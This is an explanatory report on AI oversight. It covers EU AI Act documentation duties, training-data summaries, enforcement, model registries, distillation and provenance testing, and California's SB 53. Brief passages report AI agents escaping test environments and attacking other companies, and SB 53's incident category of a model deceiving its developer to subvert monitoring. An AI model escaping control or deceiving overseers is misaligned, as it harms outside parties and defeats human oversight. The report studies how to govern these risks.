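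An overseer could avoid some of these arguments by adding a second trigger based on spending. Baker Botts explains that the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. If the spending test were an alternative to the compute threshold rather than an extra condition, it would catch a company that spent its money on experiments and reinforcement learning instead of one enormous run. Accountants already audit spending, but nobody yet audits FLOP. A small company with an unusually efficient method would still escape both tests.

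## The EU's documentation duties for model developers

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires model developers to document the training data, compute and intended use of their models, and to share some of this information with customers and the public. These duties are in force and carry fines, whereas the United States has revoked its reporting rules for large training runs. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises developers through its AI Office.

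### Who must tell what to whom

The Act calls developers "providers" and applies these duties to general-purpose AI models, which include frontier models. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the law as amended to July 2026, requires each developer to prepare:

- technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, which the AI Office and national authorities can request
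- information for companies that plan to build the model into their own products, so that they understand what it can do and can meet their own legal duties
- a public summary of the content used for training
- a policy for complying with copyright law

A developer that releases a model's weights and basic technical information under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. According to the European Commission's guidance, developers of systemic-risk models must also notify the Commission of each one and report serious incidents. They must evaluate these models, reduce their risks and protect them against cyberattack. The Commission should therefore learn about the largest models without asking, but officials may have to notice a smaller model before they can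 request its documents.

The Act describes these documents only in outline, so independent experts drew up a more detailed voluntary code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. The law still binds companies that don't sign, but they have to demonstrate compliance another way.

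### The Model Documentation Form

Companies that follow the transparency chapter record their information in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. They must give deployers the relevant parts without waiting for a request. Authorities get the parts meant for them only if the AI Office asks. The office must state its legal basis and purpose, and it may request only items strictly necessary for its task. National authorities have to go through the AI Office.

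The table shows who can see the main fields on compute, data, distribution and use. For the two kinds of authority, "yes" means they can see the field on request.

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Deployers building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Training time | Days, and chip-days by type of chip | Broad range | No |
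| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compute for a sample inference task | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total number of parameters | To two significant figures | Broad range | Broad range |
| Earlier models that the developer modified | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types of data source, such as web crawling or user data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
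| Subjects, regions and languages in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cleaning and filtering of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checks for illegal content and bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distribution channels in the EU, with level of access | Yes | Yes | No |
| Channels open to deployers | No | No | Yes |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kinds of product that can include the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

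The AI Office can use the compute fields to check one another. Take the earlier example of a model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and suppose its developer reports 700,000 H100-days. At its peak 16-bit rate, an H100 performs about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so:

share of peak rate used = 2.4 × 10²⁵ ÷ (700,000 × 8.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 40%

That is a plausible figure. If the developer reported the same compute but 2 million H100-days, the share would fall to 14%. The lower share could mean that the chips were idle or used inefficiently, or that the developer left out some operations, such as those used to generate practice answers in reinforcement learning. The comparison works only if both figures cover the same stages of training. The Form requires developers to explain how they measured compute and which period the training time covers, which helps in checking this.

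Training compute is harder to check, because the standard formula uses the number of active parameters and the Form has a field only for the total. If the example model had 1 trillion parameters in total and used 200 billion for each token, a calculation based on the total would give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the correct figure. The AI Office would have to ask for the number of active parameters.

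A national authority would see only that training took around 10²⁵ FLOP, the same order of magnitude as a run three times as large.

A developer that rents its chips may not know how much energy they used. It can then enter "N/A", but it should say what information it lacks from the compute provider. The Form has no field for the provider's name, which would have helped link the Form to the data on chips and data centres. It also has no field for evaluation results, although Article 53 lists them as part of the technical documentation.

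### What one deployer can learn

A hypothetical ten-person company in Porto builds a tool to rank job applications. It pays for API access to the example model, whose developer has signed the Code and completed the Form.

The company can learn that the developer permits the model's use in hiring, that the training data came from web crawling, licensed datasets and users, and roughly how the developer cleaned that data. It also learns whether the model is a modified version of an earlier one. This is useful, especially if the acceptable use policy forbids automated hiring decisions.

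But the company would also want to know how much Portuguese was in the training data and whether the developer had looked for biases against women or older people. The Form reserves both for the authorities. The public summary might describe the data's general characteristics, but it might not be detailed enough to answer these questions.

The company can ask for more, because Article 53 entitles it to a good understanding of the model's limitations. The legal minimum, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12*, starts with basic facts such as the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies and release date. The developer could refuse to share much more by claiming a trade secret, which the article protects. If the company thinks the developer is breaking the law, it can complain to the Commission through a dedicated channel. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the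 EU* (2026) notes that the general complaints tool doesn't cover these duties.

The AI Office would not learn from the Form that the company exists, because the Form lists distribution channels but not customers. The Form also doesn't show how many applications the tool ranks, because its inference field gives the compute for a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. The developer could find that out from its API accounts if the company is a direct customer, but if the company buys access through a cloud reseller, only the reseller may know.

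### Public summaries of training data

The European Commission published a template for the public summary in July 2025, shortly before the duties took effect. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must identify themselves and the model, give the size of each type of content within broad ranges, and describe their sources, including public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data.

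Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* adds that developers who continue training a model after release must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a material change. A company that significantly modifies someone else's model reports only the data it added. Readers therefore need both summaries to learn about all of the modified model's training data, but the original developer may not have published one.

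*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a Mozilla-supported study that developed a framework for judging the quality of published summaries and used it to grade five of them. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed and the other four passed. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss open model, received top grades throughout.

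Five summaries are too few to show how well developers in general comply. They also came from developers willing to publish, many of them in the open-source community. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can write an adequate summary, well-funded companies can too. This is convincing with regard to staff and money, but a commercial developer may have a harder task than a team that works mostly with public datasets, because it may have private licences and user data to describe and more to lose in a copyright case.

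More importantly, Blankvoort and colleagues reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any training-data summaries that followed the template, although the duty had applied since August 2025. Some companies had included a paragraph or two about training data in other documents. The researchers suspected that companies were taking advantage of the year before the Commission could enforce the duty.

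The AI Office could enforce the rules for new models from August 2026 and for existing models a year later, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). Not every missing summary is therefore a breach. A company could lack one for a model it released in 2024 without facing a penalty yet, but the extra year does not apply to models released in 2026.

As of late August 2026, many developers had still provided only incomplete information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Google and xAI have published full summaries since March.

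### Trade secrets, cost and copyright

Developers have commercial reasons to say little about their training data. Rivals could use a detailed list of sources, and copyright holders could use it in court. Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* describes developers as increasingly reluctant to disclose this data as competition intensifies, while copyright holders call for more transparency.

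Copyright holders argue that they cannot enforce their rights without knowing who used their work. A publisher that has told AI companies not to use its articles can't easily tell whether they complied. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* accepts this argument and links the public summary to the right to an effective legal remedy. It adds that the summary may help people whose personal data is in the training set. Blankvoort and colleagues say that privacy watchdogs and researchers need the information too.

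The Commission compromised by requiring different levels of detail for different kinds of source, which protects some secrets but limits what the publisher can find out. Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding documents from the AI Office, which must keep them confidential. Someone could still leak or steal the documents, but that risk is smaller because officials may request only what they need, so the AI Office does not hold every developer's complete file.

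The recommended lengths of the Form's written answers add up to only about 3,000 words, but measuring compute, tracing data sources and having lawyers check the answers will take much longer than the writing. Any company that can pay for a frontier training run should be able to afford this work. The burden is more serious for a small company with a modest model, which has to prepare most of the same documents unless the open-source exemption applies. The Commission expects signing the Code to reduce administrative work and legal uncertainty.

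### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the office can request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office also opened an anonymous reporting tool for employees and contractors, who may know of false statements that officials could not detect from the documents.

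The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv reported the requests on 26 August, so the date of 29 August in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* must be wrong.

Some of the requests asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. Others asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. These companies had not published a summary or, according to Euractiv, had not answered informal questions about copyright, so the total may include some that had published one. The Commission did not name the companies, though Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that some were Chinese.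 Officials were still reviewing the replies then and had not established any breach.

Accounts differ on how binding the first requests were. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, says the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". Mondaq says requests to model developers are legally binding and that ignoring one can lead to a fine. According to Euractiv, companies must answer, but the Commission sends a second request before fining those that don't. The difference matters less if most companies reply, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that the largest ones had answered the safety questions.

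In September the Commission began to speak more bluntly about incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked other companies. A spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It was also building secure environments to test models itself, so that it would not have to rely only on developers' statements (etailment, 2026, *EU-Kommission*).

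By 9 October the Commission had named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of its requests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Explaining these questions in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the reports did not give her officials an overall picture, and the officials had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

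Her account describes two problems. The first is the lack of an overall picture of incidents, which the AI Office can fix by asking each company for a complete list with dates, models and places. The second is that even an honest company will omit incidents it has not noticed. Finding those requires better monitoring inside the company, or reports from the organisations its agents attacked.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the November questions also covered how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. He describes an open letter in which three civil-society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers told EU leaders that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about, for example,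 compute use and evaluation results. The comparison of compute and chip-days above would be an easy first step, but both numbers come from the developer, so an independent check would need records from the compute provider.

The Act may not apply to everything that happened, because it contains exemptions for research and the agents were in tests when they escaped. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagreed about the law's reach. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was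 assessing the replies.

### Model registries

Under the EU system, most of the documentation stays with the developer until an official asks for it. *AI Model Registries*, a report by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), proposed that governments instead keep a central database of frontier models. Developers would register each qualifying model before releasing it to the public, then confirm or update the entry twice a year.

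The entry would contain much of what is in the EU's Form, including parameters, training compute, data and hardware. It would also include the results of the developer's evaluations, its security standards and its methods for monitoring the model after release. The reported compute would include post-training, which avoids one of the arguments about how to add up training runs. The proposal would not require a licence or set safety standards.

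A registry would let officials compare all the models in it without writing to each developer. They could, for example, list every model trained with more than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or see which developers had stopped reporting their evaluations. However, one database holding many companies' secrets would be a more attractive target for thieves than the EU's scattered files. McKernon and colleagues want the registry to be confidential and secure, but confidentiality would also keep outside analysts from using it.

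Registration would be enforced mainly through customers, and secondarily through fines. Organisations that use a frontier model would have to check that it was registered, which could be a quick search, and an unregistered developer would lose those customers. This would work less well for open-weight models, because someone who runs a downloaded copy at home has little reason to check and nobody is likely to notice if they don't.

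The authors cite registries in other industries, such as the EU's register of chemicals made or imported in quantities above one tonne a year. They also cite the American programme for dangerous biological agents and toxins, which uses inspections to confirm what organisations report. A model registry without inspections would have the same weakness as the EU's Form, since a false compute figure would look just like a true one. Developers would have to register a model only before public deployment, so they could use it internally for months without telling anyone.

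## Distilled and adapted models whose origin is hard to trace

In its Form, the EU asks developers to name any earlier model they modified, but an official who doubts the answer needs another way to check it. How hard it is to check depends on how the developer made the new model.

### How one model descends from another

Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model's weights. Developers call it continued pretraining when they train the model on very large amounts of general text or code. Some developers instead leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter. In all these cases the new model keeps its parent's structure, and most of its weights usually change only slightly.

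Merging combines the weights of two or more models with the same structure, often by averaging them. For example, averaging a weight of 0.30 in one model and 0.50 in another gives 0.40 in the merged model. Compression makes a model smaller. One common method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits.

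In distillation, a "student" model trains on the answers of a "teacher" model. The student can differ from the teacher in size and structure, and it doesn't have to contain any of the teacher's weights. A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's answers, in which case the student receives only grades from the teacher.

| Method | Trace in the new model | Other records |
|---|---|---|
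| Fine-tuning | Weights close to the parent's | Label on the download page, training logs |
| Merging | Weights that mix the parents' | List of parents and proportions, if the maker kept it |
| Quantization | Rounded copies of the parent's weights | Label on the download page |
| Distillation | At most, habits of wording and reasoning | Teacher's request logs, student's training data |

When one company distils another's model, each company has only part of the record. The developer of the original model can see the requests but not how the answers were used. The developer of the distilled model knows what it trained on but may have good reasons not to disclose it.

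### Family trees on Hugging Face

The main public record of an open-weight model's descent is the label its uploader adds on Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these labels to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on the platform. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Some trees reach nearly 40 generations.

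Adapted models also account for much of what people download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of Hugging Face downloads to fine-tuned models, 16% to models with continued pretraining and 4% to quantized ones. About 7% go to models adapted at least twice.

Documentation gets thinner as models are adapted. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models have a model card, a page that describes a model's uses, performance and risks. The other roughly 610,000 have none. When a derivative model and its parent both have cards, the derivative's is about half as long on average. Roughly 30% of derivative models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Missing cards are far more common among models with no recorded relatives, whose origin is also the least clear.

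Licences also differed between parent and child models in 14.98% of 320,065 recorded links, or about 48,000 cases, and the changes were mostly from restrictive to permissive. Google's Gemma licence forbids some uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the agreement. It is most often replaced by the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, which have no such terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. That is plausible, but they did not check each case for a breach, and some uploaders may have picked the wrong licence from a menu.

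The trees include only relationships that somebody recorded. A fine-tuned model with no label looks like an original, so the true number of descendants is probably higher than the trees show.

### A coding model launched without its base model's name

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes an AI code editor, launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor confirmed the connection after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot employees with the discovery.

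Cursor had permission to use Kimi's weights. In a public statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and called the arrangement an "authorized commercial partnership" through Fireworks, a hosting company. At least three companies therefore knew about the link before customers did. Cursor later published a paper on how it trained Composer 2 from Kimi's weights. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, was built the same way, but that Cursor has not disclosed the additional training data.

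A business with a policy against Chinese models could have unknowingly broken it by using Composer 2. An overseer listing the products affected by a flaw in Kimi K2.5 would also have missed Composer 2 until somebody noticed the references.

### Comparing two models' outputs or weights

A provenance test looks for evidence of descent in the models themselves, without relying on labels. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed one that only requires the ability to send prompts to the models. It has three steps:

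1. Send the same short, random prompts to the suspected child, the suspected parent and several unrelated "control" models. The prompts have no obvious continuation, because almost any model would complete a famous quotation in the same way.
2. Compare the first token of each answer, and calculate how often the child agrees with each of the other models.
3. Report a match only if the child agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with every control.

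Suppose that, out of 1,000 prompts, the child agrees with the suspected parent on 620 and with the closest control on 480. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so the 14-point gap is more than six standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance. If the child agreed with the suspected parent on only 500 prompts, the gap would be less than one standard error and the test would not show a match.

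The test found 80–90% of the true descendants among more than 600 models from Hugging Face, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct. Nikolić and colleagues compiled the larger of their two benchmarks automatically, with less checking of each model's real parents, so some apparent errors may come from wrong labels. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and frontier models can be more than a hundred times larger. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to defeat the test.

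The share of matches that are correct would fall if an overseer screened a large group of mostly unrelated models. If ten of 1,000 models descended from the suspected parent, a test that finds 85% of descendants and wrongly matches 5% of the rest would report eight or nine true matches and about 50 false ones. The test would work better for following up a specific suspicion.

A tester with access to both models' weights can compare them directly. A fine-tuned or quantized model's weights usually stay close to its parent's, while models trained separately start from different random numbers and end up with weights that have little in common. Similar weights are stronger evidence of a shared origin than similar answers, but comparing weights can't detect distillation into a student model with weights of its own.

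Similar outputs can also have an innocent cause. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of two independently developed medical models that answer alike because they share a subject. Even a correct match shows only that one model descends from another. A test that linked Cursor's Composer 2 to Kimi K2.5 would have been right, but Cursor had permission to use Kimi K2.5. To establish wrongdoing, an investigator also needs the licence or contract.

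### The distillation accusations of 2026

American developers have accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models without permission. In 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). OpenAI repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee also cites Google's report of one campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini, though Google did not attribute all such attacks to China.

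Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first detailed counts on 23 February. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid such use.

In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also called Zhipu). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. On 30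 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

Anthropic published new figures in September and blamed seven companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives counts for five of them. The counts cover different periods, so the table's last column converts them into daily averages. All the counts are minimums, and a dash means neither Anthropic's February post nor EconoTimes gives a figure.

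| Accused company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May–July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May–July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
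| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – | – |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. The 14 days may have been unusually busy, though. DeepSeek's count is 80 times higher than in February, which could mean it sent far more requests or Anthropic got better at recognising them.

### What outsiders could check

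Anthropic says it attributed each campaign in its February post "with high confidence", using network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It did not name those companies or publish the logs. Outsiders can therefore check that the figures add up, but they cannot check whether a particular account belonged to Moonshot.

The government's advisory may not be an independent source. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, so the agencies may have relied partly on its data. Cloud companies that resell Claude could check some of the counts against their own logs. An independent auditor could also inspect a sample of Anthropic's logs under a confidentiality agreement.

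Even a verified count of exchanges would not show what the accused company did with the answers. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This fits an attempt to collect training data better than it fits ordinary use by programmers. But only MiniMax's training records could confirm that the answers went into a model, and the counts don't measure how much the answers improved it. Anthropic claims that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but EconoTimes points out that the disclosures do not quantify this.

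OpenAI has published less. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* noted in February that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had not explained its accusations in detail. OpenAI did tell the House committee that DeepSeek's R1 model showed "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" consistent with OpenAI's models. That is weak evidence by itself, because a model can also pick up ChatGPT's phrases from web pages where people have posted its answers.

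The accused companies have said little in public. CNN asked DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot for comment in February, but its report included no reply. After Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not responded to the state-run Global Times before publication. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back.

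China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington had earlier denied the accusations and said Beijing takes intellectual property seriously. None of these replies addresses the number of exchanges or explains what the accounts were for. Tian is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees. Anthropic's complaint is about fraudulent accounts and the use of Claude to train competing models.

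It is less clear which laws such conduct breaks. CNN wrote that Anthropic accused the companies of "illegally" extracting Claude's capabilities, but Anthropic wrote "illicitly" in its post and referred to its own terms and regional restrictions. Tom's Hardware said the practice violates American export controls, but the House committee wants Congress to define unauthorised distillation as a controlled transfer of technology, which suggests existing controls do not clearly cover it. The committee also recommends referring suitable cases for prosecution under economic espionage and computer fraud laws.

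In October, Anthropic said early results showed that new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99% while blocking fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. Outsiders cannot verify these percentages either.

Distillation can also give a downstream product hidden ancestors. Anthropic did not say which Kimi models Moonshot had trained on Claude's answers. If Kimi K2.5 was one of them, Composer 2 would be partly descended from Claude, and Cursor might have no record of it.

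### The EU's one-third guideline

A company that adapts someone else's model may become responsible for documenting it in the EU. The European Commission's guidelines treat the company as the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the earlier example of a model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the line is:

2.4 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

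The table applies the standard training formula to that model, which has 200 billion active parameters. The second row gives the result if a developer trains on 151 million answers, the count for Alibaba, and each answer is 2,000 tokens long.

| Modification | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.015% |
| Training on 151 million distilled answers | 3.6 × 10²³ | 4.5% |
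| Continued pretraining on 5 trillion tokens | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 75% |
| Continued pretraining on 7 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | 105% |

Most adaptations therefore fall far below the compute threshold. Merging and quantization need little or no training, so they hardly count toward it. The threshold spares a small company from documenting a model it has barely changed and knows little about. But compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, since a short round of fine-tuning can remove its safeguards.

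The guideline also appears poorly suited to distillation. It compares a modification with the model the developer started from, and the developer of a student model usually starts from a model of its own. In that case, Claude would not be the "original model" in the calculation, no matter how many of its answers were used to train the student.

Composer 2, by contrast, seems to be well above the line. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from Kimi K2.5. Cursor's own training would then have used three times as much compute as the base model, or nine times the one-third line. The Decoder reports the quarter as a share of pretraining only, but Cursor would still be above the line on that reading. Cursor would have a developer's duties if it offers Composer 2 in the EU and the model counts as general-purpose, which Cursor might dispute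 for a coding model. Under the Code's Form, it would have to tell deployers that Composer 2 was built from Kimi K2.5.

To apply the test, a modifier needs to know the original model's training compute, which many developers keep secret. If the modifier can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold for modifying a model with systemic risk at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For the example model, this would lower the threshold by more than half. A company adding 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would then take on a developer's duties if the original figure was unknown, but not if it was public.

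## California's SB 53 and the state laws that followed

The federal duty to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations ended in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold eight months later. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

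In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down. He then convened a group of experts, who recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which companies manage the risks and disclose how they do it, and the state checks what they disclose. An analysis for the California Assembly describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

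### Which developers SB 53 covers

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by counting its training stages as separate runs. The earlier federal proposal might have allowed this. The law doesn't specify whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two, so a developer could still try to halve its total.

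A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained or started to train such a model and has used or intends to use that much compute. A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model with a little extra compute therefore appears to fall outside the law.

The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up could pass the compute threshold long before it earned that much. If it rented H100s at $2 an hour and ran them at 40% of their peak 16-bit rate, 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. The start-up would have to publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework.

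SB 53 imposes some duties on frontier developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue, but its section on civil penalties names only large developers. A smaller frontier developer that concealed an incident would therefore break the law without risking a fine under that section. CalMatters (2025) reported that the law only targets companies with $500 million in annual revenue, which is accurate for the fines but not for the duties.

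SB 53 doesn't require developers to register or to disclose their training compute. If a company publishes nothing, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is breaking the law or is below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027, considering, among other things, whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

### What developers must disclose

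A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must address ten topics, including tests for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The developer must review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons. The law doesn't set a level of safety that the framework must achieve.

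Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report lists the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and the developer's website and a way to contact it. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The report doesn't have to include training compute or data sources, both of which the EU's Form covers. A model that stays inside the company doesn't need a report, and giving a model to outside testers doesn't count as a release.

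Large developers also assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. Every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" they choose, they send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response. This information is unusual and potentially valuable, because an overseer otherwise learns little about a model before its release. But the law doesn't require OES to review the summaries, and OES may show them only to staff with a specific need to know.

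| Information | Who must provide it | Who receives it | Who checks it | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Anyone, on the developer's website | Nobody routinely | The framework, with redactions |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Anyone, on the developer's website | Nobody routinely | The report, with redactions |
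| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | OES | The law requires no review | Nothing |
| Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | OES within 15 days | OES must review the report | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours | That authority | Depends on the authority |
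| Employee's warning | Voluntary | Attorney general, a federal authority or a manager | Whoever receives it | Anonymised yearly summary of warnings the attorney general reviewed, from 2027 |

Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' warnings from public records requests. OES and the attorney general can pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

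SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers must not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer who works on training data and sees something alarming may not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report illegal conduct. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

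A large developer can be liable for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a materially false statement about its risks, or fails to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Penalizing developers for not following their own frameworks makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a commitment to suspend training if a model passes a particular test is much easier to enforce than a commitment to take "appropriate measures".

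### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
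4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

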